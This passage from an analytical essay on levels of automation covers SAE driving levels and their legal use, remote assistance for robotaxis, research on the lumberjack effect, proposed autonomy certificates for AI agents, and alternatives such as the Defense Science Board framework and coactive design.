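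SAE also rejects the inference that a feature is unsafe because it does not meet a level's definition. A supposed Level 4 feature that sometimes needs a remote person to take over the driving is a Level 3 feature, but it is not necessarily more dangerous for that reason. A Level 4 feature being tested stays at Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it throughout, because the level reflects the planned product. This rule is useful to engineers but unhelpful to anyone sharing the road with the test car, who would want to know who is supervising the car now.

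*It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), by Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, criticises the levels more broadly. It argues that they encourage people to see progress as a move towards cars that need no human involvement, and to think only about how a driver and a machine divide the work. This leaves out much of what makes automated driving possible, including the roads, the people who maintain them, other road users and staff who support the cars remotely.

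SAE can reply that its levels don't imply a progression and that the operational design domain covers the roads. That is true to the text of the standard, but the domain specifies only the conditions a system needs, not who provides them. If a shuttle works because a city has built a fence and pays someone to clear the snow, the Level 4 rating still goes to the shuttle alone. Stayton and Stilgoe's point is therefore stronger for a government estimating the cost of an automated service than for an engineer who only wants to know whether the driver may look away.

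### Laws with levels and laws without

SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal, but regulators use them. In August 2026, China issued a mandatory safety standard, effective 1 July 2027, for cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, and manufacturers must test it in simulation, on closed tracks and on the road. ABC Color's *China regulará los vehículos autónomos para garantizar que operen con seguridad* (2026) adds that manufacturers must tell users clearly what the system can and cannot do. According to the Turkish news report *Çin'in L3/L4 Otonom Sürüş Standardı Onaylandı*, the rules also cover monitoring of whether the driver takes over. This monitoring matters most at Level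 3.

The levels only partly determine which systems the Chinese standard covers. The standard excludes automated parking, although SAE classifies a feature that parks an empty car as Level 4. It also excludes Level 2 systems, which are far more common. According to ministry data cited by Global Times, 70.5 percent of passenger vehicles have them.

Using SAE's levels in law is risky because, under J3016, the manufacturer decides a feature's level. A company could build a system that drives almost entirely by itself, tell drivers to supervise it, and call it Level 2. If a law places its strictest duties on Level 3 and above, the company could avoid those duties while drivers use the system as if it were Level 3. A regulator can prevent this by judging the feature itself, but it then needs a test that SAE doesn't provide.

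The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use the levels. Its test is whether a vehicle's makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and whether the vehicle can do so safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The government decides whether to authorise the vehicle and specifies where and in what circumstances the feature may drive.

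The Act then divides features by whether they need a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over on request. This is close to SAE's boundary between Levels 3 and 4, but the legal consequences are much clearer. While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. The vehicle must give that person enough time to take over, and must be able to respond safely if they don't. This safe response is the backup that Inagaki and Sheridan found missing from Level 3. If a feature doesn't need a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle's journeys.

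The maker's intention still counts in the British test, so a company might avoid it by insisting that a human supervise the vehicle. The Act partly guards against this by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself. Its safety principles refer to careful and competent human drivers, much as the Chinese standard does, so the two countries set similar goals although only China uses the levels. The Act still needs detailed regulations, and in June 2025 the government said it planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

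### Remote help for cars without drivers

A car with no driver inside can still depend on people. SAE distinguishes remote driving, in which someone elsewhere operates the car, from remote assistance, in which someone gives the car information or advice so it can continue its trip. A remote assistant might confirm that a lane is closed and suggest another route, while the car steers and brakes. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists terms for remote support among that year's main changes.

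A car's level can depend on what a remote person does for it. If the person has to take over the driving when the system fails, the car is at Level 3 even with nobody in it. If the person only advises, and the car can always reach a safe stop by itself, it can be at Level 4 or 5. A pedestrian who sees an empty driver's seat cannot tell which arrangement the car has.

Remote assistance has become a regular job. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group run by an affiliate of SAE, published guidance on training remote assistants. AVSC (2026) calls their work important to supporting Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles, and covers their qualifications, refresher courses, screens and well-being. Cars.ru's *В России уточнили порядок применения беспилотных автомобилей* reports that Russia's revised rules no longer require a driver in the vehicle during normal operation at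 Levels 4 and 5, but that a remote dispatcher may step in when a vehicle leaves its design conditions.

"No human needed" is therefore wrong for many of these services, but SAE's new wording, "human driving not needed", can be right. One reason the 2021 edition avoided the word "autonomous" is that it treats a system that depends on outside help for important functions as "cooperative rather than autonomous". A robotaxi that cannot finish some trips without an assistant would arguably be cooperative. Under the definition based on a stated task, it may be autonomous at steering through traffic but not at completing every trip.

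When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat to monitor each ride. The employee's presence does not determine the system's level under SAE's rule about test vehicles, but a car would not be travelling autonomously under the British definition while someone watched it so that they could intervene immediately.

A car stopped in traffic may have reached a minimal risk condition, but its passengers may still need help getting out or getting home. In March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped suddenly in the streets of Wuhan because of what ABC Color reports as a "system error". Passengers were stuck for a time and traffic was disrupted, but nobody was hurt.

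During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat such junctions as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that they sometimes requested that a remote assistant confirm their reading of the scene. The cars sent more requests at once than the assistants could answer promptly, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

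The number of assistants a fleet needs therefore depends on whether its cars need help at different times or all at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. Those 500 requests an hour keep about eight assistants busy. A company with 20 on duty can handle that load, but if a power cut makes 300 cars ask at the same moment, the same 20 assistants need 15 minutes to answer them all. Every car stays at Level 4 while it waits.

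## Whether levels predict how well people perform

Designers often choose a level hoping it will predict how well people will work with a machine. The usual prediction is that more automation improves routine work and lowers the workload, but leaves people less aware of what is happening and worse at recovering when the machine fails. For example, a driver who follows a satnav will probably arrive sooner and with less effort than one who reads a map, but is less likely to know where they are if the satnav fails halfway.

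Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence for it is a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" stands for degree of automation, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues defend the effect against critics who found no such trade-off among nuclear plant operators. Three of these four researchers also worked on the meta-analysis.

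### Eighteen experiments

The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The tasks included finding faults, making decisions with a computer's advice, and keeping readings within limits.

The researchers ranked degrees of automation by level and by stage of the task (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting). One version of a system counted as more automated than another if it automated the same stage at a higher level, automated a later stage, or both. They declined to rank a system with more automation at an early stage against one with more at a later stage, because nobody knows how many levels equal one stage. The surveillance drone and the airliner's collision-avoidance system would have been such a pair. None of the 18 experiments required this kind of comparison, so the results concern versions of one system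 that are fairly easy to rank, not machines of different kinds.

The researchers then compared the ranking by automation with a ranking by performance, using Kendall's tau, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how well two rankings agree. For example, if people do significantly better with the highest of three degrees of automation than with the other two, and perform no differently with those two, their performance gets the ranks 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and tau is 0.82. The table gives the average tau for each measure and the number of experiments whose results went in the direction the researchers predicted.

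| Measure | Average tau | In the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 0.51 | 12 of 16 |
| Main task after the automation breaks down | −0.34 | 5 of 9 |
| Second task while the automation works | 0.29 | 3 of 8 |
| Second task after the automation breaks down | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 6 of 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 5 of 11 |

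The benefit for routine work is clear. The evidence for worse recovery is weaker but still significant, with a *p*-value of 0.03. The result for awareness only just reached the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers warned against relying on it. The evidence for lower workload is weaker than reported. The researchers give a *p*-value of 0.056, but the *t* statistic beside it, −1.28 from 12 experiments, corresponds to about 0.11.

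Some experiments found the opposite. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 test of their ten ways of dividing tasks between person and machine, people rated their workload higher with more automation, and their awareness improved.

The measure of awareness also overlaps with performance. Some experiments asked people directly what was going on, but the researchers also counted certain mistakes, such as following wrong advice from the computer without noticing, as a loss of awareness. Poor awareness and poor performance are therefore partly linked by definition.

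Tau also gives only the direction of an effect, not its size. Suppose automation saves a crew ten minutes on each of 1,000 start-ups but fails once, and the crew then needs three extra hours to recover. The crew saves 166 hours and loses three, so the automation is worth using unless the slow recovery wrecks a turbine. Tau could be the same whether or not the turbine is wrecked.

### The step from analysing to choosing

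The meta-analysis also claimed that recovery suffers most when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. A program that diagnoses a patient leaves the doctor to choose a treatment. If the program also recommends the treatment, the doctor can agree without thinking the case through, and may struggle if the program stops working. People tend to remember what they produce better than what they read, which may be why choosing keeps them aware of the situation.

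In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine work. For recovery it was −0.90, far stronger than the −0.34 across all the experiments. But only two of the six measured recovery, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and both came from teams that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The boundary is therefore a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

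If it is right, a designer should pay more attention to which stage a machine automates than to how high its level of automation is. The researchers doubted that a medium degree of automation would give the benefits without the drawbacks, because every increase seemed to add some risk. They advised keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions when recovery matters a lot.

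### Nuclear operators

All but four of the experiments tested students, who may learn a laboratory task in a few hours. Nuclear plant operators have much more training, and they work in crews. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) re-examined four studies run in realistic simulators. The OECD's Halden Reactor Project in Norway ran three of them, and the fourth used a simulator at the French electricity company EDF.

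In a Norwegian study from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Experts identified 17 moments when the operators had probably lost track of the process, compared with 127 when they were in the loop. After examining the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the operators had not lost track as expected. However, the experiment varied factors such as displays, staffing and difficulty, not the degree of automation, so it can't show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

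A 1998 study raised a more basic problem, which is how to determine a scenario's level of automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by level. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check this classification by counting automatic and manual actions and adding up their durations, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula they used.

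Suppose that in one scenario, the machine takes ten one-minute actions and the crew takes two ten-minute actions. In another, the machine takes four ten-minute actions and the crew takes three one-minute actions. The first is more automated by number of actions, but the second is more automated by time. If evaluators can't agree on a scenario's level, no experiment can show what that level predicts.

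The other two studies, both from 2002, did vary the degree of automation. They used computerised procedures, which guide operators through the steps of a job and may carry out some of the steps automatically.

The French experiment found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after failures. Judging by its statistics, it had only about six participants, if each tried all three degrees of automation. They worked alone and did not have to use the system. One slide describes them as mostly engineers, but a later one lists them as licensed operators.

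The Norwegian experiment compared manual procedures with three degrees of automation and found no effect on response time, task performance or workload. Contrary to the prediction, awareness was better with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning call this effect large (a partial eta squared of 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1), but that figure comes from a test for a steady rise across the four conditions. The overall comparison had a *p*-value of 0.05, and its *F* statistic corresponds to a partial eta squared of only about 0.11.

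The table lists these two experiments alongside the four in the meta-analysis that did not use students. The figures are taus, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Participants | Routine work | After a breakdown | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, not experts at the task | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
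| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – | – |
| Nuclear, French simulator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear, Norwegian simulator | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |

Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that such results give designers of complex systems little reason to trust the trade-off. They add that the meta-analysis would presumably look stronger without the realistic studies, and the published figures support this. With only the student experiments included, the average tau rises from 0.51 to 0.66 for routine work and falls from −0.29 to −0.40 for awareness.

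The table is weaker evidence about recovery because four of its six rows have no recovery figure. The meta-analysis cites the experiment with airline pilots as finding worse performance when automation failed, but gives no tau for that result. Its recovery figures cover only complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the job by hand.

### A broken valve and a broken computer

Jamieson and Skraaning later published an experiment, apparently the Norwegian one, as a test of the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues reply that it tested something else, because the failure was a valve that did not close, while the computerised procedures kept working. Procedures that help people deal with faults could well improve their response to a stuck valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to switch the procedures off or make them give wrong instructions.

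That objection is convincing. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it cannot show whether operators gained something in normal running and lost it in a failure. The researchers acknowledged this gap, although their earlier table had listed the experiment's result under routine work.

In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. Automation can work as its designers intended and still cause an accident because a sensor gives it false readings, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Their argument suggests that switching a computer off is a poor model of many real failures, although the stuck valve still doesn't count as a failure of the aid.

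The awareness result is also open to question. The experimenters asked operators which readings were important rather than what the readings were. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the questionnaire on the grounds that it responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another simulator experiment. That suggests it measures something useful, but not necessarily what an operator needs to know during a failure.

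The operators' opinions fitted the lumberjack effect better than their performance did. With more automation, they reported more out-of-the-loop problems and rated cooperation with the system lower. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. Experienced operators might sense a risk before it affects their performance, or they might dislike an unfamiliar system. The ratings are a good reason to look for a problem, but they don't establish that performance suffers.

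Finally, only eight crews worked under each condition. Suppose more automation slows down four crews in five. A two-sided test that counts slower crews, with the usual 5 percent threshold, would detect this effect only if all eight crews were slower, which would happen 17 percent of the time. The actual tests used more information than a count, but they could still have missed a real effect.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion that complex workplaces provide no good evidence for the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues call the question open. These positions are closer than they sound, because control room designers have no good evidence either way about whether the lumberjack effect applies.

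### Levels as models

The two sides had already debated in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, who had helped create the ten allocations, opened it with a critique of levels as models of how people behave. He accepted that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results, but wanted to repair the approach rather than abandon it. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) calls for a fuller description of each level, including its likely effects on performance, workload and awareness both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong.

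The replies differ over whether levels can support such predictions. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off and argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others would address some of Kaber's concerns. According to Kaber, one reason to elaborate it is that people's responses do not change smoothly from level to level. They would jump, for example, at the boundary between analysing and choosing.

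Mica Endsley, the other creator of the ten allocations, also expects more automation to make people less able to take over, but she does not attribute this to the level alone. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she says that the more reliable a machine is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know when it fails. Operators of a machine that fails every day could therefore be much better prepared to take over than operators of a machine at the same level that fails once in five years. The model she proposed in *From Here to Autonomy* also includes trust and how people monitor the machine.

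Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that better models of this kind will predict much. They think simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not carry over to the other. They also quote a 1985 warning that such predictions need large amounts of data about human performance that will probably never exist.

The numbers support that warning. To test 1 percent of the 10,000 possible four-stage profiles, with 20 people each, researchers would need 2,000 people for a single kind of task. Kaber could fairly answer that designers consider only a few profiles, so the rest don't need testing. But researchers would still have to repeat the tests for each new kind of work.

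A scale that predicts performance badly might still help designers list their options. Kaber calls levels handy and is reluctant to give them up without a replacement. He would use the original ten allocations early in a project to find workable ways of dividing the work, then add other methods later. In Endsley's model, the level is one of several design choices, another being the interface. According to Kaber's summary, Missy Cummings, an engineer who also replied, sees no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems.

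Jamieson and Skraaning support their case with reports from industry. Some airlines had defined levels of automation for their pilots as a simple hierarchy. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several of them later abandoned the hierarchy, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

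The airlines' experience is the better evidence because it came from daily use. It counts against using a single hierarchy for a whole cockpit, but not against giving each feature its own level. The silence at the drilling workshop shows only that no one there defended levels.

Even Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 scale, thought a science of dividing work between people and machines might be unachievable. EE World quotes his view that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". This is a more modest claim than saying that a level predicts performance, but designers who accept it can still use levels when deciding what to try.

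### When the task, training or display changes

People can behave differently even at the same level of automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed results from earlier research on partly automated (Level 2) cars, which the driver must still supervise. Some studies found unsuitable levels of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. Level 2 defines the driver's official role, but how much the driver has to do differs between an empty motorway and a crowded city.

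A study of computer-based procedures for nuclear operations suggests that where designers put information and controls can also affect performance, even if the operator makes all the same decisions. The study (Hall et al., 2023) found some benefits when the procedures included plant readings but not built-in controls. It does not test the boundary between analysing and choosing, because an operator who uses a built-in control still decides what to do.

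In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens restated the lumberjack effect but added that transparency, which supports people's awareness, can reduce the problems that follow a failure. For example, a navigation aid might show that it has lost its satellite signal and is estimating its position from speed and direction. This would leave the user better prepared to take over without changing the aid's level. The meta-analysis found no such benefit from better displays, though it included too few experiments to rule one out.

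Training affects how well people perform when automation returns a task to them, and relying on automation can erode that training. Kaber describes a paradox in which drivers may lose the skill to handle moderate hazards faster than engineers can automate the response to them. Suppose drivers safely handle 95 percent of these hazards when they are well practiced, but only 85 percent after years of relying on automation. If the car handles a fifth of the hazards perfectly and leaves the rest to the driver, together they handle 88 percent. They would do worse than a driver who had never used the automation, at least until it improved.

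Practice with failures also affects performance. People often miss the first failure of an automated system but are better at noticing later ones. An experiment that stages several failures in a short session may therefore make operators look more alert than they would be after years without a failure. None of the experiments in the meta-analysis trained people by showing them a failure beforehand.

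The trade-off may be different with AI agents. The meta-analysis measured recovery among people who had to take a job back after automation broke down. An agent often makes a mistake and carries on, so the user's main problem is noticing the mistake. Observations of ordinary use, such as how often experienced users interrupt an agent, can't show whether closer supervision helps, because people choose how closely to supervise. A fair test would randomly assign users to approve each step or review the finished work, plant mistakes in what the agent does, and measure how many mistakes users catch and how long they take to catch them.

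Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a program and ten are faulty. Users who approve each change take 100 minutes and catch seven of the faults, while users who review the finished program take 30 minutes and catch six. Spending 70 more minutes to catch one more fault may be worthwhile for software that controls a hospital pump, but not for a game. The experimenters could also test how well users understood the program by asking them to repair it a week later without the agent.

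Levels are most useful for comparing versions of one system, when the same people do the same job with the same display. A version that selects actions as well as analysing information will probably do better in routine work than one that only analyses it, but its users may cope worse without it. But suppose one hospital's software recommends treatments to senior doctors who often practise without it, while another's only diagnoses patients for trainees who have never worked alone. The programs' levels give little basis for predicting which hospital will cope better when its software goes down.

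## What levels are still good for, and what could replace them

A level can help a regulator decide which rules apply, or help a nurse decide whether she has to stay with a machine, even if it is little help in predicting how well a hospital will cope when its software fails. Defenders of levels can point to many everyday decisions like the regulator's and the nurse's, which people have to make quickly and with little information.

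### The case for levels

Laws need thresholds because a company has to know, before it sells a machine, whether it must register it. Lawmakers often draw lines through things that change gradually. People gain the right to vote on a particular birthday, although their judgment develops over years. Testing each voter's maturity might be fairer in principle, but people would keep disputing the results. A law that drops numbered levels still needs a line. Unlike China's driving standard, the British Act does not use SAE's levels, but it still depends on whether someone is monitoring the vehicle.

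Buyers and users need a short description, and a crude one that most people read can prevent more mistakes than an exact one that few people read. To use invented figures, suppose a manufacturer publishes 60 pages on what its hospital delivery robot can do alone. Reading them would prevent 90 percent of the mistakes that staff make about the robot, but only one person in ten reads them, so they prevent 9 percent overall. A label on the lid prevents only 30 percent of mistakes among those who see it, but if 80 percent of staff see it, it prevents 24 percent overall. The manufacturer can also provide both.

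A rough word also becomes more useful when everyone shares it. If ten manufacturers each have their own exact scheme, a buyer who wants to compare any two may need 45 translations, one for each pair. With a common scheme, the buyer needs only ten, one for each manufacturer, and can still compare all ten machines, though with some loss of detail. This benefit depends on people using the word in the same way, which officials don't always do with "human in the loop".

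Designers can also avoid much of the criticism of levels by assigning them to individual functions instead of the whole machine. Endsley's diagram of design choices sets levels from fully manual to fully autonomous against functions such as recognising objects, guidance and targeting. It also includes the question "When?", so a designer who follows it would decide when each level applies.

### Certificates for AI agents

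Feng and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for using levels officially. Their "autonomy certificate" would be a digital document stating the highest of their five levels at which an AI agent may operate. It would apply to an agent with a particular technical specification, which includes its AI model, prompts and tools, in a particular environment. The developer would store it with the agent's other data, where other developers and other agents could read it.

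An independent body would issue the certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a private company. The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which would argue that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which set out the arguments and evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. The body would then run its own private tests. If the results supported the case, it would issue the certificate. If not, it would ask the developer to revise the agent or the case.

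Suppose a developer wants a level 3 certificate for the research assistant, which would consult its user as it works. The certificate would cover one model with one set of prompts and tools. If the developer later added a tool that could change a database, the agent might need to ask for approval in new situations, so the certificate would lapse. It would also lapse if the developer moved the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, where the user and agent could divide the work in new ways. The developer would have to apply again, although the issuer could review a minor change more quickly.

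An agent's level would help testers decide what to examine most closely, which might be long-term planning for agents at levels 4 and 5, and the parts that decide when to ask the user for agents at levels 2 and 3. Certificates could also help engineers who combine agents from different developers. If every agent were at level 1, they would all wait for instructions, while agents all at level 5 might communicate so little that people would find the whole system hard to steer or debug.

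Feng and colleagues tie certificates to a specification and an environment, and so concede much of the argument from changing states. Neither the research assistant nor its model has a certified level on its own. A developer who offers an agent with three models, four sets of tools and five environments might need 60 certificates, one for each combination. Prompts are part of the specification, so a developer who edits them every week could need 52 renewals a year. Some changes are outside the developer's control, such as a new layout on a website the agent uses.

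The proposal takes less account of the argument from many functions, because a certificate still gives one level for everything the agent does under the stated conditions. That level is a maximum, so the agent's most autonomous function determines it. Suppose an agent edits documents without involving its user but leaves every decision about payments to them. It would need a level 5 certificate because of the editing, and a company that cared only about payments might reject it even though it was suitable. This mistake errs on the side of caution, and separate certificates for editing and payments would prevent it.

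It is also hard to prove that an agent never exceeds a level. If an agent consults its user whenever it should in 300 test tasks, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it fails to do so in less than about 1 percent of tasks. An agent that does 10,000 tasks a day could therefore still exceed its level up to about 100 times a day. An autonomy case would be stronger if it relied on a control outside the AI model, such as banking software that refuses a payment until the user approves it, because the issuer could inspect the control as well as count the agent's mistakes.

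### Measuring shares of the work

A single threshold can hide a large change below it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. If AI did 90 percent of a laboratory's work in almost no time and people did the rest at their usual speed, the laboratory would work ten times as fast, but it would still fall below a threshold set at full automation.

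Tests of what a model can do don't measure this change either. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* makes this point about public benchmarks such as CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. But a laboratory whose researchers spend most of their time deciding what to study next might gain little from a model that can rerun old studies. Anthropic concludes that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

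In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which grades pieces of its AI research and development work and reports shares of that work rather than a single level for Claude. By this measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic labels this level AL4, and people still supervise the work.

Reporting shares of the work avoids the problem with averaging levels, which is that the average can change with the numbers assigned to them. To find the share that Claude leads, we only need to sort the pieces of work into those it leads and those it doesn't. That share is 26 percent however the levels are numbered.

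The share of work that Claude leads depends on how people divide the work into pieces. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 pieces. If someone splits each of those 26 in two and leaves the others whole, Claude leads 52 of 126 pieces, or 41 percent, although the work is the same. Weighting each piece by the time a person would need to do it would prevent this, but people work at different speeds. The share also doesn't show whether Claude led the most important work or mainly routine jobs.

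Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. Those models might rate a similar model's work too generously. Surveying employees instead would have its own problems. METR's review cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

A constant bias could not explain most of the rise, however. If the models had always wrongly counted 5 percent of other work as led by Claude, the February figure would have been about 5 percent or more, but it was under 1 percent. To explain most of the rise, the bias would have to have grown between February and August, perhaps because a different model did the rating or more of the work was close to the boundary. Outside experts could check this by grading a sample from both months without knowing which month each piece came from.

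### The Defense Science Board's three views

In 2012, the Defense Science Board's task force advised the Pentagon to abandon levels and offered a candidate framework to replace them. Designers would examine a system from three points of view and decide each time which tasks should go to the computer and which to people. The task force expected the Pentagon to refine the framework.

Designers would first consider the different people who use a system. The operator of a drone controls its movement, sensors and communications, and monitors its condition. A team leader plans and replans the mission, and coordinates several drones. A mission commander assesses the wider situation, makes plans and decisions, and manages contingencies. The task force calls these ranks "echelons", and found that most automation served the lowest one. Commanders still worked largely by hand to match dozens of aircraft,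 each with several possible sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets. Assigning the aircraft a level of autonomy would not have revealed this gap, because the work that computers could have taken over was done at headquarters.

Next, designers would consider the phases of a mission. Before the mission, a computer might plan the route and handle the take-off. During it, the computer could steer between waypoints and watch for events that make the plan obsolete. Afterwards, it could land the drone and sort the data. The three ranks have nine functions in total, so with three phases there are 27 allocations to decide.

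Finally, designers would consider five trade-offs, which the table paraphrases.

| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best results in expected situations, and the ability to cope with surprises | The system becomes brittle |
| Plans | Efficiency and thoroughness | People or software stick to a plan that no longer fits |
| Impact | Central and distributed control | Coordination costs too much |
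| Perspectives | Local and global views | People have too much data and decide slowly |
| Responsibility | Short-term and long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down |

The task force takes its examples from drones already in use. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85, day and night, and it was not unusual for 170 people to support one patrol. The task force treats this as a problem of fitness, because commanders pushed the drones to the limits of their new abilities. Its example for perspectives is the Predator drone, whose data increased the number of analysts needed by 30 percent, though only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. An air force that looked only at how well the drone flew could miss both problems, and a higher level of autonomy for the drone would not necessarily solve either.

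The trade-offs are worth asking about, but the framework does not specify how much efficiency to give up for how much resilience. The task force chose examples in which the trouble had already happened, so they show that the trade-offs can help explain a failure afterwards, which is easier than predicting one. The terms can also be hard to tell apart. In one list, the task force describes "impact" as being about local and distant views and "perspectives" as being about central and distributed action, the reverse of its own table.

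A regulator could not use the framework to decide whether a drone needs special approval. But the framework can be combined with levels. Designers could give each of the 27 allocations its own level and use the trade-offs to decide whether that level is a good choice.

### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method that starts from what people and machines need from each other. Designers divide a job into small tasks and ask who can do each one and who could help. They then give each possible performer and helper a colour. For a performer, green means able to do the task, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means able to do only part of it, and red means unable to do it at all. For a helper, green means the help makes the work more efficient, yellow means it makes success more reliable, orange means the task requires it, and red means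 no help is possible.

The designers then decide which kinds of help to support, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. For example, a robot in a 2001 thesis by Fong could avoid obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive through one. When it was unsure, it sent a picture to a person's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question, and if no answer came in time, it decided for itself. For this to work, the person had to be able to see the obstacle, count on the robot to ask before going on, and change what it did by answering.

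This shows designers the drawbacks of a change that levels represent only as more autonomy. In their earlier article, Johnson and colleagues imagine a computer that finds options when a person asks for them and then waits for a request to select one. If it no longer waits, it may reach a higher level. But the person can no longer see the options beforehand or direct the choice, so they can't use any knowledge that would have led them to choose differently.

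The 2014 team used coactive design in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, where each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The table shows how the team shared the first part of that task.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can help | What someone must see | What someone must be able to direct |
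|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Operator | Robot, by sending video | The operator sees the scene | The operator marks the hose's position for the robot |
| Walk to the hose | Robot | Operator, by giving the position, but not with balance | The operator sees whether the marker has drifted away from the hose | The operator moves the marker back |
| Position the hand | Robot or operator, but neither reliably | Each can help the other | The operator sees in advance whether the arm can reach | The operator moves a virtual arm or single joints |
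| Check the grip | Operator | Robot, by updating a 3D model | The operator sees the hand from any side | The operator corrects or repeats the grasp |

The last row mattered most when the team tried to automate the grasp. They recorded a successful series of movements and had the robot repeat it, but this often failed. The robot could not check its own grip, and the recording gave the operator no chance to check it either. The team then let the operator step through the recording and see each movement in advance, but after a failure they still had to abandon the recording and make a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

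In five attempts at the hose task, the team used an average of ten recordings per attempt, and half of the recordings ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 failed even with the operator's help, but the team recovered from all eight failures. The first version worked worst, yet it would rank above the last on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it gave the operator no chance to intervene.

Rarely used controls also mattered. Operators used the virtual arm for 99 percent of their commands to the robot's arm and moved single joints for the rest. The team reports that it would have failed three of the five attempts without the single-joint commands. A description of how the operator usually controlled the arm would have left them out.

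The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. It did so by letting the robot and operator exchange more data, although DARPA had penalised heavy data use to encourage autonomous solutions. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one contest, and the same people developed, used and assessed the method. Their extensive work on the robot's walking may have helped as much. To measure the effect of coactive design, similar teams would have to build the same system with and without it. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented their tools without the method.

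### How far the argument against discrete levels reaches

Coactive design's developers reject levels of autonomy for a whole system, but they still use colours to sort abilities into four discrete categories for each task. The objections to levels may therefore apply to discrete categories in general, or only to using a single category for a whole system.

Suppose a delivery robot does ten tasks. It may work by day or night, on dry or wet ground, and with or without a network connection, which makes eight states. If every pair of task and state gets its own label, the robot needs 80 labels. Steering might be at level 2 at night on wet ground without a connection, and at level 4 by day on dry ground with one.

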